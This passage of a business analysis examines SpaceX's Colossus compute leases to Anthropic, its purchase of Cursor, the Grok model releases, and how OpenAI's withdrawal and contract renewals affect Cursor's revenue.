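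In the second quarter, before it owned Cursor, SpaceX earned $1.6 billion from the Colossus leases. This confirms the doubt about Everest Group's explanation that SpaceX needed a coding tool to make money from Colossus.

The theory about business revenue proved right, but indirectly. SpaceX came to depend on what companies pay for AI, including AI for coding, but Anthropic made the sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. If it paid SpaceX the full rent, 22 cents of each dollar that customers spent on Claude went to SpaceX. A bank whose programmers used Claude Code was contributing to SpaceX's revenue even if it had never considered using SpaceX's own model, Grok.

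This gives SpaceX two conflicting interests. It gains when a company replaces Claude with its own Grok, but it also needs Anthropic to keep selling enough to pay its rent to SpaceX. The conflict is mild in the short run because the rent is a fixed monthly sum that doesn't fall when Claude loses a customer. It would matter more when Anthropic decided whether to continue or expand the lease. The lease brings in far more than Cursor does, so SpaceX would gain little by winning coding customers if it lost Anthropic as a tenant and couldn't quickly find another.

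Competing with a tenant also costs SpaceX rental income, because it cannot rent out the chips it uses to train Grok. Musk told analysts that he expected to use "maybe 10%" of SpaceX's computing capacity to train Grok, and that this share would fall over time. SpaceX measures its capacity by the electricity its chips can draw. It expected to have a little over 2 gigawatts at the end of the year, a tenth of which is about 200 megawatts.

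The estimated third-quarter rent works out to $23.6 billion a year, or about $12 a watt if SpaceX had 2 gigawatts in use. At that rate, 200 megawatts would rent for $2.4 billion a year, about as much as the segment's annualized revenue from all its subscriptions and data licensing, including X's. Musk guessed $30 to $50 a watt for Nvidia's newest chips, presumably per year, which would put the lost rent at $6 billion to $10 billion a year.

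In April, commentators thought that any capacity SpaceX didn't use for Grok would sit idle. By autumn, SpaceX could rent that capacity to a paying customer, so the case for buying Cursor now depended on Grok becoming good enough to earn more than the rent. SpaceX may well be right to give up the rent, because a leading model could earn far more.

The leases are also central to SpaceX's plans. Johnsen said in August that revenue would reach an annualized $100 billion in December, including Cursor, and that cloud services would contribute the most. To meet that target, SpaceX needs $8.3 billion in revenue that month, compared with an average of $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter. At $4 billion a year, Cursor would supply 4 percent of the target. S&P Global (2026) also reported that management expected cloud services to remain the largest source of near-term growth.

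Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI boom needs businesses outside the technology sector to eventually pay for AI products, EconoTimes reported. SpaceX's leases delay that need, because Anthropic and Google can pay rent for a while out of investors' money or other profits. But the rent will last only if their own customers keep spending. SpaceX's filing doesn't break down its AI revenue by customers' industry, so readers can't tell how much comes from businesses outside the technology sector.

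### The Grok models after April

SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July, about three months after it started working with Cursor. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's chief operating officer, told investors that companies had responded well and that token consumption had "tripled out of the gate". On the August call, neither Shotwell nor Musk credited Cursor with the model.

Tripling use is a good start, but the base was low. By April, Grok's traffic on OpenRouter had fallen so far that three times as much would still be less than a third of its peak the previous November. SpaceX's own count covers much more than OpenRouter, so the base for that count may have been higher. Revenue could also have grown more slowly than use. If SpaceX had halved the price per token to attract developers, three times the tokens would have brought in only one and a half times the revenue.

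Grok 4.6 was the first model that Cursor publicly claimed a part in. Cursor wrote on August 14 that the model "provides an early look at what we can now build together". It was released on August 12, two days before SpaceX completed the purchase, so the companies must have done the joint work under April's compute agreement, which SpaceX would have had even without buying Cursor. Grok 4.6 is evidence that the partnership could produce a model, but not that SpaceX needed to spend $60 billion to get one.

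SpaceX signed the binding agreement in June, before it released either model. That is further evidence against Granda's April view that the purchase would depend on the joint training, although SpaceX may have seen promising early results by then.

Musk said in August that Grok 4.7 was three or four weeks away and that Grok 5 would follow before the end of the year. He said SpaceX would train Grok 5 on all the data it had produced in almost a quarter of a century of building rockets and satellites, which he thought would make Grok "by far the best engineer". In its prospectus, SpaceX had instead stressed Cursor's records of programmers at work. The two sources could complement each other, since a model would learn about physical engineering from rocket designs and test results, and about software from Cursor's records.

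Looking back over the past year, Musk also called Anthropic's Claude 4.5 one of AI's milestones and "a shock to the system". This was unusually generous praise from the head of a rival company, and it is fairly good evidence that the wish to catch up in coding was sincere. He had less to lose by praising Anthropic than he might have, because it was by then also a major customer.

Shotwell gave the clearest statement of a commercial motive by a SpaceX executive when she told investors that SpaceX looked forward to combining its engineers with Cursor's and benefiting from "a combined sales capability". Shareholders had sent in several questions about a joint product plan, but Musk declined to discuss it before regulators had cleared the purchase. US antitrust law requires merging companies to operate separately until they are allowed to close, and regulators can fine them for "gun-jumping"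 if they coordinate too soon. SpaceX therefore could not have had Cursor's salespeople sell Grok under joint management before August 14, which is another reason to expect little from the third-quarter results.

SpaceX dropped the Cursor name in December and now runs the combined coding business under the name Grok Build. The change makes it harder to judge whether Cursor helped Grok. A company that paid $100,000 a year for Cursor in July and renews at the same price for Grok Build counts as a Grok customer, although SpaceX earns nothing extra.

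### Rival models and Cursor's customers

In August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. This was the first large test of Granda's warning about neutrality. He had also written in his April note for PitchBook that xAI had "no clear path to competitive parity" with the leading laboratories. If that was still true, Cursor's customers were losing access to some of the best models just when its new owner most wanted them to use Grok.

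When Cursor announced that the deal had closed, it promised customers "more capable models at lower cost" through SpaceX's computing power and did not mention Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Cursor's website listed both Grok and Composer as its own models, so the purchase gave it a second in-house alternative to the outside models that had made its sales unprofitable.

OpenAI's departure could improve Cursor's finances if customers accepted a replacement. OpenAI had expected more than $1 billion in annualized revenue from Cursor. If Cursor moved $1 billion of that work to Grok or Composer at a quarter of the cost (a hypothetical ratio), it would save $750 million a year. That would offset nearly all of the $800 million annual loss that Sacra's margin estimate implies on $4 billion in sales.

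If the customers left instead, Cursor would lose revenue. Sacra estimated that Cursor had $120 in costs for every $100 of sales, so $1 billion of OpenAI's models supported about $830 million of Cursor's revenue, a fifth of the total. Most customers used more than one model, so the loss would probably be smaller. But a company that used GPT for its hardest work might cancel its entire contract if it thought the alternatives were worse.

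Anthropic had cut off Windsurf's access to Claude in a similar situation, and Claude Code competed directly with Cursor. But Cursor was a paying customer, and Anthropic depended on Cursor's owner, SpaceX, for a large part of its computing. SpaceX could hardly push Claude out of Cursor without annoying Anthropic, its largest tenant. The computing lease may therefore have protected customers' choice of models better than any promise from Cursor could. There is no direct evidence that either company reasoned this way.

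OpenAI's exit also makes any growth in Grok's use among Cursor's customers weaker evidence of progress. Some customers had to replace GPT, and the easiest replacement was the model that Cursor's owner was promoting.

The third-quarter accounts could not have shown a loss of customers even if many had decided to leave. A company with a yearly contract usually stays until renewal. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, only 13 percent of those contracts came up in the 48 days after the closing. Suppose a quarter of all business customers intended to leave at the first opportunity. Just over 3 percent of all business customers would have left by the end of September, and Cursor would have lost an even smaller share of the quarter's revenue, because most would have left partway through the period.

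Individual subscribers, who provided around 35 percent of Cursor's revenue in June, can cancel within a month and would be the first to leave. Cursor reportedly lost money on them, so their departure might reduce SpaceX's revenue but improve its margin.

Independent data is not much clearer about the effect of the purchase. Cursor had been losing ground to Claude Code long before SpaceX owned it, and Ramp's October count of businesses paying SpaceXAI does not separate Grok's customers from Cursor's. To distinguish the purchase's effect from the earlier trend, an analyst would need to know how many existing customers renewed, and how much they spent, before and after August.

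The October–December quarter will be the first to include Cursor for all three months. At its June pace, Cursor would contribute about $1 billion. The last of the yearly contracts signed before the purchase will come up for renewal in August 2027.
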